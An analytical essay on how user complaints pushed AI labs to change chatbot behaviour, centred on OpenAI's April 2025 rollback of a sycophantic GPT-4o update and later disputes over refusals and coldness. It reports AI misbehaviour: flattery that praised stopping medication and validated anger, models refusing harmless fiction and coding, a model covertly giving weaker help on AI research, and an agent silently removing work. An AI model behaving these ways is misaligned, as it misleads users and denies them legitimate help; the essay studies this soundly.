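In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because users complained loudly about its flattery. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and it expected this one to be fairly subtle.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon posted screenshots of flattering responses. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes one in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. In another, it reassured someone who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three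 cows and two cats.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI researcher initially blamed the old prompt, but the company later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

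### What made the update more sycophantic

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part.

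OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial, but they could still cause trouble together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old training process scores a candid reply to the kiosk owner 0.10 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs data cuts that lead by 0.06, and another change cuts it by 0.05. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.01 and reinforcement learning begins to favour it.

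Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes the primary reward signal or compares versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. The evidence on memory is even weaker, because OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its suspicion about memory is plausible, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested.

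Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer version of the same explanation in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams reviewed the update's components and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

It isn't clear whether training on thumbs data was new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used it as an extra reward before. Willison read it the same way and was surprised. But the first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. If OpenAI had already been using it without much trouble, the problem was probably how much weight it had in this update, or what else changed with it.

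The mechanism fits the rival explanation based on users' preferences at least as well as it fits the complaint hypothesis. OpenAI didn't report how much of the effect came from extra approval and how much from a lack of disapproval.

### The decision to release it

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. In these A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH. Four employees told the reporters that users were also more likely to return to HH daily.

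The offline evaluations generally looked good too, including those meant to test behaviour. But none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet made that work part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The only warning came from people who tried the model by hand. In OpenAI's account, some expert testers felt it was "slightly off". They were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said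 the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's version and the Times version differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem before the launch. Both could be right if staff talked about sycophancy among themselves but nobody had made it a formal reason to hold back a release. OpenAI acknowledges having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The Times version reflects worse on the decision to launch, because a diagnosis is much harder to overrule than a vague feeling that the model is off.

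OpenAI had to weigh favourable test results against the testers' unease. It launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and said a week later that this had been the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI's own account supports their main points, including the good A/B results, the testers' unease and the reason for releasing the update anyway. It doesn't mention higher return rates, but it says the company's A/B tests measure patterns of use, and a spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return. The claim that return rates rose is therefore credible, though it rests on the four employees, and nobody has said how large the increase was.

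### Why a version that users liked caused an outcry

This episode is evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis, in which complaints only ever push laboratories towards agreeable assistants. Users noticed the flattery and complained about it, and OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT less agreeable, within about four days of the first release. OpenAI acted on the complaints even though users had preferred the flattering version in an A/B test.

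The A/B test may have given no warning partly because it was small. OpenAI said that only a small number of users took part, whereas 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose one user in 100,000 is annoyed enough by the flattery to post about it in public. A test on a million users would then produce about ten posts, which nobody would notice among the other posts about ChatGPT. A release to 500 million would produce about 5,000. Most users could be happy with the update in both cases.

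The people who complained may also have wanted something different from an assistant than most users did. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, suggests that most users accept flattery if it isn't too obvious, while an influential minority want an AI to challenge them. Romero offers no data on the size of either group, but the suggestion fits the contrast between the A/B results and the reaction of those Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users". A laboratory that pays more attention to these people than to average users would hear more objections to flattery than appear in its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

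Screenshots probably helped as well, because they showed replies to people the model wasn't flattering. Someone who has just decided to stop taking their medication may be glad to hear that ChatGPT is proud of them, and so may not complain, but a stranger who reads the exchange on Reddit can see that the reply might be dangerous.

Some users also deliberately tested the model for flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention one who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The model replied that it "has potential". That user easily recognised the flattery because they already knew the idea was bad. The kiosk owner, who wants to know whether their idea is good, would be much less likely to post the reply as a joke.

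Public posts therefore revealed a problem that had not shown up in OpenAI's ratings and usage figures. But they work best for failures that a stranger can recognise at a glance. A screenshot in which ChatGPT wrongly agrees with someone about pension rules wouldn't spread far, since most readers couldn't see what was wrong. Some of the April complaints were about an ordinary inconvenience that anyone could see in the replies. eWeek reported that users found the relentlessly positive tone got in the way of actual answers.

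OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These behaviours seem more dangerous than calling someone a genius, but a user who is already angry may see nothing wrong with a reply that takes their side.

### Was only the extreme version a problem?

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that HH was so flattering that it failed conspicuously, and that users still put up with milder flattery. If so, the versions before and after HH should also have been sycophantic but caused far less outcry.

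OpenAI's choice of replacement fits this prediction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI gave it a less flattering system prompt but did not go back further, because that would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

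Some users had noticed the flattery before HH. eWeek traced the problem to the March update, and Romero saw complaints build up over roughly ten days before they rose steeply. So milder flattery drew some complaints, but not enough to make OpenAI withdraw GG.

Some of the people most affected did not complain. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that no human had ever understood them so well, and that it was helping them make sense of the universe's mysteries. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were useful evidence of a quiet failure, but no count of complaints would include them because they were enthusiastic. After the April update, Connor Leahy, an AI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, received at least ten times as many "universal theories" of intelligence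 and consciousness as usual, though Leahy called this purely anecdotal.

Such signs may have been available on Reddit since around May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, using software to find recurring topics and tracking how common each one was. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise almost immediately after the launch. Many of these users were happy. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% were personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

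Dai and colleagues also tested whether anyone could have spotted the rise at the time. Their method repeatedly compares new posts with older ones and raises an alert when a topic has grown significantly. It would have raised one about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's behaviour became a public controversy. However, they chose that topic in hindsight, and an earlier set of topics produced no alert. Therapy and attachment also differ from sycophancy, and some of those users may have been right that ChatGPT helped them. The study is better evidence that a change in how people used the model can go on for months without complaints than of how much the model flattered them.

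### Sycophancy scores before and after

The best test would be to run the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and the version it replaced on the same prompts, and compare how often each flattered or wrongly agreed with the user. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a comparison, so it isn't clear how much more sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

The GPT-4o that users still had a few months later was more sycophantic than the model that replaced it in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test report for the new model, compares the most recent GPT-4o with the new default model, gpt-5-main. In an offline test on messages that might prompt a sycophantic reply, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users, which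 means GPT-4o was sycophantic three to four times as often.

These figures support the reply. OpenAI started withdrawing HH after about three days, but then left users with a still clearly sycophantic GPT-4o for more than three months. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o again between the rollback and the August tests. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward signal, so GPT-5 may do especially well on tests that resemble that score. The figures from real conversations are percentage changes, which don't show how common sycophancy was to begin with.

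GPT-5 didn't eliminate the problem either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT's own interface, found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and pushed back more. But it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The conversations were about delusions, so ordinary users would probably see less sycophancy. The audit also found that the version of GPT-5 for developers behaved very differently in August and October, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a single score for any of these models.

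The evidence suggests that milder sycophancy was common both before and after HH, and that complaints about it weren't enough to force a withdrawal. This is consistent with a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a quiet failure draws enough complaints to force a withdrawal only once it is blatant. But if we call flattery blatant whenever people complain about it, no outcry could count against the hypothesis. Avoiding this would require scoring a series of versions with the same test and checking whether complaints rise in step with sycophancy or jump only above some level.

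In the August figures, sycophancy was down by about two-thirds or more compared with a version that OpenAI had been willing to keep. This is also a problem for the claim that laboratories fix only blatant failures, and it doesn't support Romero's April prediction that OpenAI would make ChatGPT's flattery less obvious without really reducing it. The outcry probably contributed to the reduction. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI mainly concluded from the episode that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, and it sped up work that had already begun. A complaint about the worst version can therefore lead a laboratory to measure and reduce milder failures that few people reported.

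### What OpenAI promised to change

Across its two accounts, OpenAI promised to do the following:

- treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only a proxy measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
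- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
- in some cases, let users who volunteer try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction";
- refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- let users choose between several default personalities, and look for ways to include broader public feedback in ChatGPT's behaviour;
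- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Of OpenAI's promises, the first would have made the most difference in April. Under the old process, favourable ratings could outweigh the testers' unease, but under the new one that unease could be enough to stop a release before the public complained. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues for giving the expert testers a veto, which others would have to persuade them to lift. OpenAI's promise is weaker, because the people who approve a launch still decide how seriously to take the testers' impressions.

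A new test for sycophancy helps only if it detects the problem. Shortly after the rollback, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what such a test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix.

OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. Lowe thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, also quoted in the *Post Mortem*, objected to any reward that comes from users. He thought it tolerable that a model that learns to exploit a maths test will produce some wrong answers that pass, but a model that learns to exploit users' approval will get better at manipulating them. OpenAI keeps the data because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong,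 and discarding it would lose information about real failures.

The *Post Mortem* proposes, as a compromise, using thumbs data to assess models but not to train them. That would have removed one likely cause of the April update's flattery, but it wouldn't have prevented the release. OpenAI launched the update because of its A/B test results, and those tests use thumbs ratings to assess models.

The promise to weight long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness. The change might catch flattery that people tire of after a week, but not flattery they go on enjoying, and HH's users were already more likely to come back. With a choice of personalities, people who dislike flattery could switch to a blunter version, while those who like it could keep it. OpenAI could then receive fewer complaints from the users who had alerted it to the problem in April.

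## Backlash against cold, refusing and preachy models

The April 2025 rollback showed that complaints about flattery can lead a laboratory to make its assistant less agreeable. Laboratories also receive the opposite complaints, that their models refuse too much, lecture or sound cold. If the hypothesis is right, laboratories should respond to those complaints at least as quickly, and the fixes should usually make their assistants more agreeable.

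### From Claude 2.1 to Claude 3

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023), its release post of 21 November, advertised a significant drop in hallucinations. In its March 2024 announcement of Claude 3, carried by AIwire (2024), the company also advertised fewer refusals and admitted that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily.

*The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's technical report on the new models, describes how the company measured the change. On XSTest, a set of about 200 harmless prompts, Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% and Claude 3 Opus refused 9%. A model that never refused anything would score perfectly on those prompts, so Anthropic also tested its models on WildChat conversations, including toxic ones that a good model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer.

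Anthropic used customer and user feedback to build further tests from harmless queries that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse. In one published comparison, Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus outlined a structure for it.

The company states that it did not train Claude 3 on prompts or replies from its users. Complaints must therefore have affected the model mainly through the staff who wrote the tests and decided what to improve, rather than through a reward signal based on votes. Refusals are easy to report to staff because a customer can forward the refused prompt, whereas a customer who believes undeserved praise sees nothing to report.

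This is good evidence that complaints influence training, but not that they make models sycophantic. A model can become more accurate at telling a novel from a real plan to cause harm without flattering the novelist.

### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it stopped offering GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT. Complaints filled Reddit's main ChatGPT forum almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a model that their work depended on, or suspected that OpenAI was now sending their questions to cheaper ones. Others missed GPT-4o. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said it had helped them through anxiety and depression, and praised its "warmth and understanding". Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* found people on several platforms, including the Chinese site Xiaohongshu,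 who called GPT-5 "mechanical", "rigid" and "somewhat condescending", although many others praised it as more professional and capable.

OpenAI reversed its decision within days. Platformer dates Altman's promise to bring back GPT-4o to Sunday 10 August, while Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours of the launch. GPT-4o returned only for paying users. Altman also raised the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people used in their work.

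The reversal gave paying users access to a model that had been sycophantic about four times as often as GPT-5 in OpenAI's A/B tests.

OpenAI also changed GPT-5. *OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT's personality as users rage* (Griffin, 2025) reported that by 13 August Altman was promising a warmer personality that would be less "annoying" than GPT-4o's. The update came about a week after GPT-5's launch. *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* (Tom's Guide) reported that OpenAI described the update as adding "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" and "Great start". The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

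OpenAI's announcement gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't check the claim that the warmer personality was no more sycophantic. The claim is plausible, because an assistant can say "Good question" and then disagree. If true, it counts against the last step of the hypothesis, since OpenAI answered complaints about coldness without making the model more sycophantic. OpenAI also had sycophancy tests for the new personality, which it hadn't had before the April update. But the result depends on what those tests counted as sycophancy. A grader that treats "Great start" as ordinary politeness would miss the flattery when the user's start was poor.

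Some users disliked the update because of these touches. One wanted ChatGPT to "dispense information parsimoniously" and asked OpenAI not to make a "silent majority" suffer because of a "vocal minority". Another thought the change served people who get attached to AI at the expense of those who use it as a tool.

The August complaints may have been partly about change itself. Platformer compares ChatGPT with Google Docs, whose developers release new features slowly because users hate change. The April update made ChatGPT more flattering and the August one made it less warm, and people complained about both. If they mostly object to sudden changes, a laboratory will get complaints whichever way it changes an assistant, and those complaints will tend to keep the assistant as it is.

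### Attachment and grief

Users have also become attached to the personalities of models other than GPT-4o. On 2 August 2025, about 200 people held a mock funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, which Anthropic had recently shut off, and mourned the loss of its voice. Users can become attached to a model's spoken voice too. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* describes users' anger at the retirement of ChatGPT's voice modes.

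*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard study of how people react to such changes. Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In the first, in February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The second was the launch of GPT-5.

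The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts that expressed sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both apps wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

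The overall rise on the ChatGPT forum probably includes annoyance about usage limits and missing models, which began the same week. The posts about loss are better evidence of grief, though the researchers measured language and didn't assess anyone clinically. De Freitas expects Redditors, who are more likely to be heavy users, to react more strongly than the average person.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied communities of people with AI companions. People's reactions to the end of a companion depended on how humanlike they thought it was, whether the ending seemed final and whom or what they held responsible. The researchers expect more such endings as regulators require protection for vulnerable users, so some of the grief will come from changes meant to make the models safer.

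Users take time to become attached to a model, which may help explain why OpenAI could withdraw the April update so easily. Users had it for only a few days, whereas GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when GPT-5 replaced it. A warm, agreeable model may draw few complaints while it is available and many when it is removed, so it would become harder to replace the longer a laboratory kept it available.

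### The "Code Orange" and GPT-4o's retirement

By October 2025, OpenAI's leaders were also worried about growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

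The account comes from four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. The line about competition is a direct quotation, but the one about the safer model is the reporters' paraphrase, so Turley may not have blamed the safety changes themselves. The article gives no usage figures showing whether GPT-5 was less engaging than GPT-4o. A company can also pursue 5% growth without changing a model's personality, for example by improving search.

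OpenAI's public actions fit the report, though. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI then offered personalities including "friendly", "quirky" and "candid". In its notice of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who had wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. There is therefore strong evidence that complaints about coldness influenced later models, but weaker evidence that OpenAI acted because a safer model was less engaging, since that claim rests on the internal message.

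GPT-5, the model these users found cold, was better for some people at risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

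OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates GPT-4o's appeal, because free users couldn't choose it and paying users had to select it themselves.

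GPT-4o's supporters protested again, complaining that GPT-5.2 was cold, partly because of guardrails meant to discourage the close relationships people had formed with the older model. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and some users tried to recreate it through OpenAI's API.

This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the planned date, though developers could still use it. The company had given two weeks' notice and already added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models. It could also cite low usage, which it couldn't do in August. Loud complaints from a small group apparently weren't enough to keep the model in ChatGPT, but they had already influenced its successors.

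### GPT-5.2's manner and the GPT-5.3 Instant release

In its retirement notice, OpenAI also promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". On 3 March 2026 it released an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. The company wrote in the release post, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), that the update "directly reflects user feedback". OpenAI had heard that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could have answered safely and sometimes sounded preachy. It also admitted that the model's tone could feel "cringe".

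In one example from the post, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant first says it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offers physics lessons and help with fiction. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's weight and speed and starts calculating.

Users don't always want more warmth. In another example, someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI calls this unnecessary and unhelpful, and has also cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." Unrequested comfort can be as conspicuous as a lecture, because it implies that the user is upset when they have only asked a question.

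OpenAI's replacement answer still flatters the user. It says dating in the city is "harder for high-quality people", whom it describes as thoughtful and emotionally deep, and tells the user that they might not be the problem. It also drops the older reply's suggestions that the user might be moving in too narrow a social circle or repeatedly choosing unavailable partners. A single pair of replies can't show how the two models differ in general. But OpenAI chose this pair to demonstrate an improvement, which consists of removing the reassurance that people had noticed.

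OpenAI also used complaints to test factual accuracy. In one test, which used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 22.5% less than earlier models when it could search the web and 9.6% less when it couldn't. A test of flattery built the same way would miss any flattery that users didn't notice.

### What the safety scores can and can't show

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) shows mixed results. Each score below is the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules, so higher is better. The last three rows come from long simulated conversations, and the others from difficult examples based on real use.

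| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 |
| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
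| Self-harm (simulated) | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 |
| Mental health (simulated) | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Emotional reliance (simulated) | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.992 |

OpenAI acknowledges that the model did worse than both predecessors on sexual content, and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. Compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, failures rose from 7.4% to 13.4% on the sexual content test and from 7.7% to 10.5% on the first self-harm test. The declines on graphic violence and violent wrongdoing had low statistical significance. The graphic violence decline had low significance despite being the largest, so that test probably contained few examples.

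OpenAI also reviewed replies during online experiments and saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm. It promised to investigate why these results differed from the offline ones. They could differ because the offline tests use deliberately difficult cases, which are rare in everyday use. For sexual content, the company pointed to separate safeguards in ChatGPT and reported no online result.

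It is unclear whether complaints about refusals made the model less safe. A model that refuses less readily could well make more mistakes on dangerous requests, a trade-off Anthropic described in its Claude 3 report. But in that case failures on non-violent wrongdoing should also have risen, and they fell from 16.8% to 7.9%. OpenAI had also changed the model's web search, factual accuracy and creative writing, and training for more "immersive" prose might lead to more graphic scenes. Separating these causes would require comparing two versions of the model that differed only in tone and readiness to refuse.

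The health results don't suggest that the model simply became less careful either. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, its overall score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. It got worse at emergency triage, by 10.1 percentage points on one group of criteria, but 4.0 points better at expressing uncertainty that nobody could have resolved. The model therefore improved at giving useful caveats even though OpenAI had promised to cut needless ones.

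None of the scores measures sycophancy. The closest is emotional reliance, which improved from 0.952 to 0.992. The card also has no score for over-refusal, which users had complained about, so it can't show how much OpenAI reduced it.

### Disputes over Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT since the spring of 2026

Anthropic faced a new round of complaints about refusals in April 2026, after it released Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media reported that a stricter safety filter was blocking ordinary programming, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed more than 30 such complaints that month on the code-sharing site GitHub.

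In June, researchers were furious that Anthropic had designed Claude Fable 5 to give less effective help when it detected certain work on building advanced AI. They had learned this from the model's system card, which stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Someone who got a weaker answer would have had little reason to suspect anything. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and, as Willison reported, began visibly passing such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

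In this case, complaints made a quiet failure conspicuous, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. But the outcry depended on Anthropic's own disclosure. Laboratories rarely know enough about their models' flattery to disclose it so precisely, because nobody deliberately programs it.

Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (July 2026) describes more familiar problems. Its author asked Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused even after the author explained that it was fiction, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. The author thought that several recent models had become preachier, but met real resistance only once in about half a dozen later chats. Anthropic's pilot users had reported similar problems before Sonnet 5's release.

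Users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) traces the dispute to a post on 24 November by Pietro Schirano, who said that Claude undermined machine-learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating company, then claimed that Claude had agreed to build a filter based on skin tone but later removed it without saying so. Other users were more troubled by the filter than by its removal.

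Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, answered Schirano the next day and posted a longer explanation on Friday. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He suggested that some of the reports showed "overcaution", in which the model too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task. Anthropic was working to reduce this in future models. If Kozloski's account is accurate, the failure was quiet but the opposite of flattery, and someone found it by reviewing what the model had done. Arbus noted that other AI agents may also catch Claude's mistakes. If people increasingly use one model to check another, they may notice more quiet failures of every kind.

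The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026) reports that Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, asked users on 8 July what it still couldn't do well. He got more than 1,700 replies and responded to the ten he considered most important. The requests included exporting research reports to another Google product and switching models during a chat. Woodward was in effect asking for missing features, so users were unlikely to complain about undeserved praise.

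In September, The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected reports that an August update had made Gemini block harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to the Markdown text format. The app's rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars afterwards. The source is an anonymous blog devoted to AI's faults, and the drop may have had other causes. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, found that over 60% of more than 1,200 readers polled thought Gemini had got worse, but the complaints behind that poll were mainly about misunderstandings and poor performance.

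Google has also been criticised for being too friendly. In *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, Mehta (2026) describes a Reddit user who searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" and felt that Google's AI summary was "flirting" with them. People may want less warmth from a search engine than from a chatbot.

OpenAI has since made ChatGPT too impersonal in one small way. It had instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often, and some users then found that ChatGPT no longer used their names unless they asked. In December 2026, the company admitted that it had overcorrected and began to roll out a fix (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*).

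### How fast the companies moved, and in which direction

The table compares the episodes for which the timing is reasonably clear, including the April 2025 rollback.

| Complaint | Response | Time taken | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by Claude 2.1 | Fewer refusals in Claude 3 | Under four months from Claude 2.1's release | More permissive |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Return to an earlier version | About four days from the first release | Less agreeable |
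| Loss of GPT-4o and coldness of GPT-5 | GPT-4o restored, then GPT-5 made warmer | About three days, then about a week | Warmer |
| Refusals and preachiness of GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 33 days from OpenAI's promise | More permissive, with less reassurance |
| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 | Visible switch to another model | Within the same month | More open, but no more permissive |
| "Sabotage" by Claude | Explanation, with a fix promised for later models | Three days to the full explanation | More obedient, if the fix works |

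OpenAI responded to complaints about flattery in April 2025 about as quickly as it responded to complaints about coldness in August, which is evidence against the idea that only complaints about coldness get a quick response. Both times it could restore an existing model. Reducing refusals took longer, probably because it required training and testing a new model. The speed of a response may therefore depend more on whether an existing model can be restored than on what users complain about.

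Google is hard to place in this comparison. Woodward answered users' feature requests within days, but it isn't clear how the company responded to the complaints about its filters.

In most of these episodes, users wanted an answer without a lecture, a familiar personality or an honest account of what the model was doing, rather than agreement. A laboratory can provide all of these without flattering them. The clearest exception is GPT-4o's return in August 2025. Its warmth came with a high rate of sycophancy, and paying users could keep choosing it for another six months.

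## News coverage, lawsuits and regulators

Reporters, lawyers and regulators also put pressure on laboratories over conversations they weren't part of. A hostile reply makes an easy news story because one screenshot shows both what the assistant wrote and what was wrong with it. A reporter can check that the screenshot is genuine, ask the company for comment and publish the same afternoon.

Misplaced agreement takes much longer to prove. If a chatbot tells someone that they are right to distrust their mother, a reporter can't tell from the reply alone whether the advice is sound or disastrous. The reporter also needs the rest of the conversation, some knowledge of the person's life, and evidence of what they did next and whether they would have done it anyway. Much of this is in a private chat log, whose owner may be dead, too embarrassed to share it, or still inclined to believe the chatbot.

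### Bing, Gemini and Grok

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023, and within a week some of them were posting hostile replies they had received. When one user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and wrote, "You have not been a good user." On 16 February the New York Times published Kevin Roose's account of a two-hour chat in which Bing told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft had already blamed the odd behaviour on chats of 15 or more questions. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per chat and 50 a day, and it began loosening those limits four days later.

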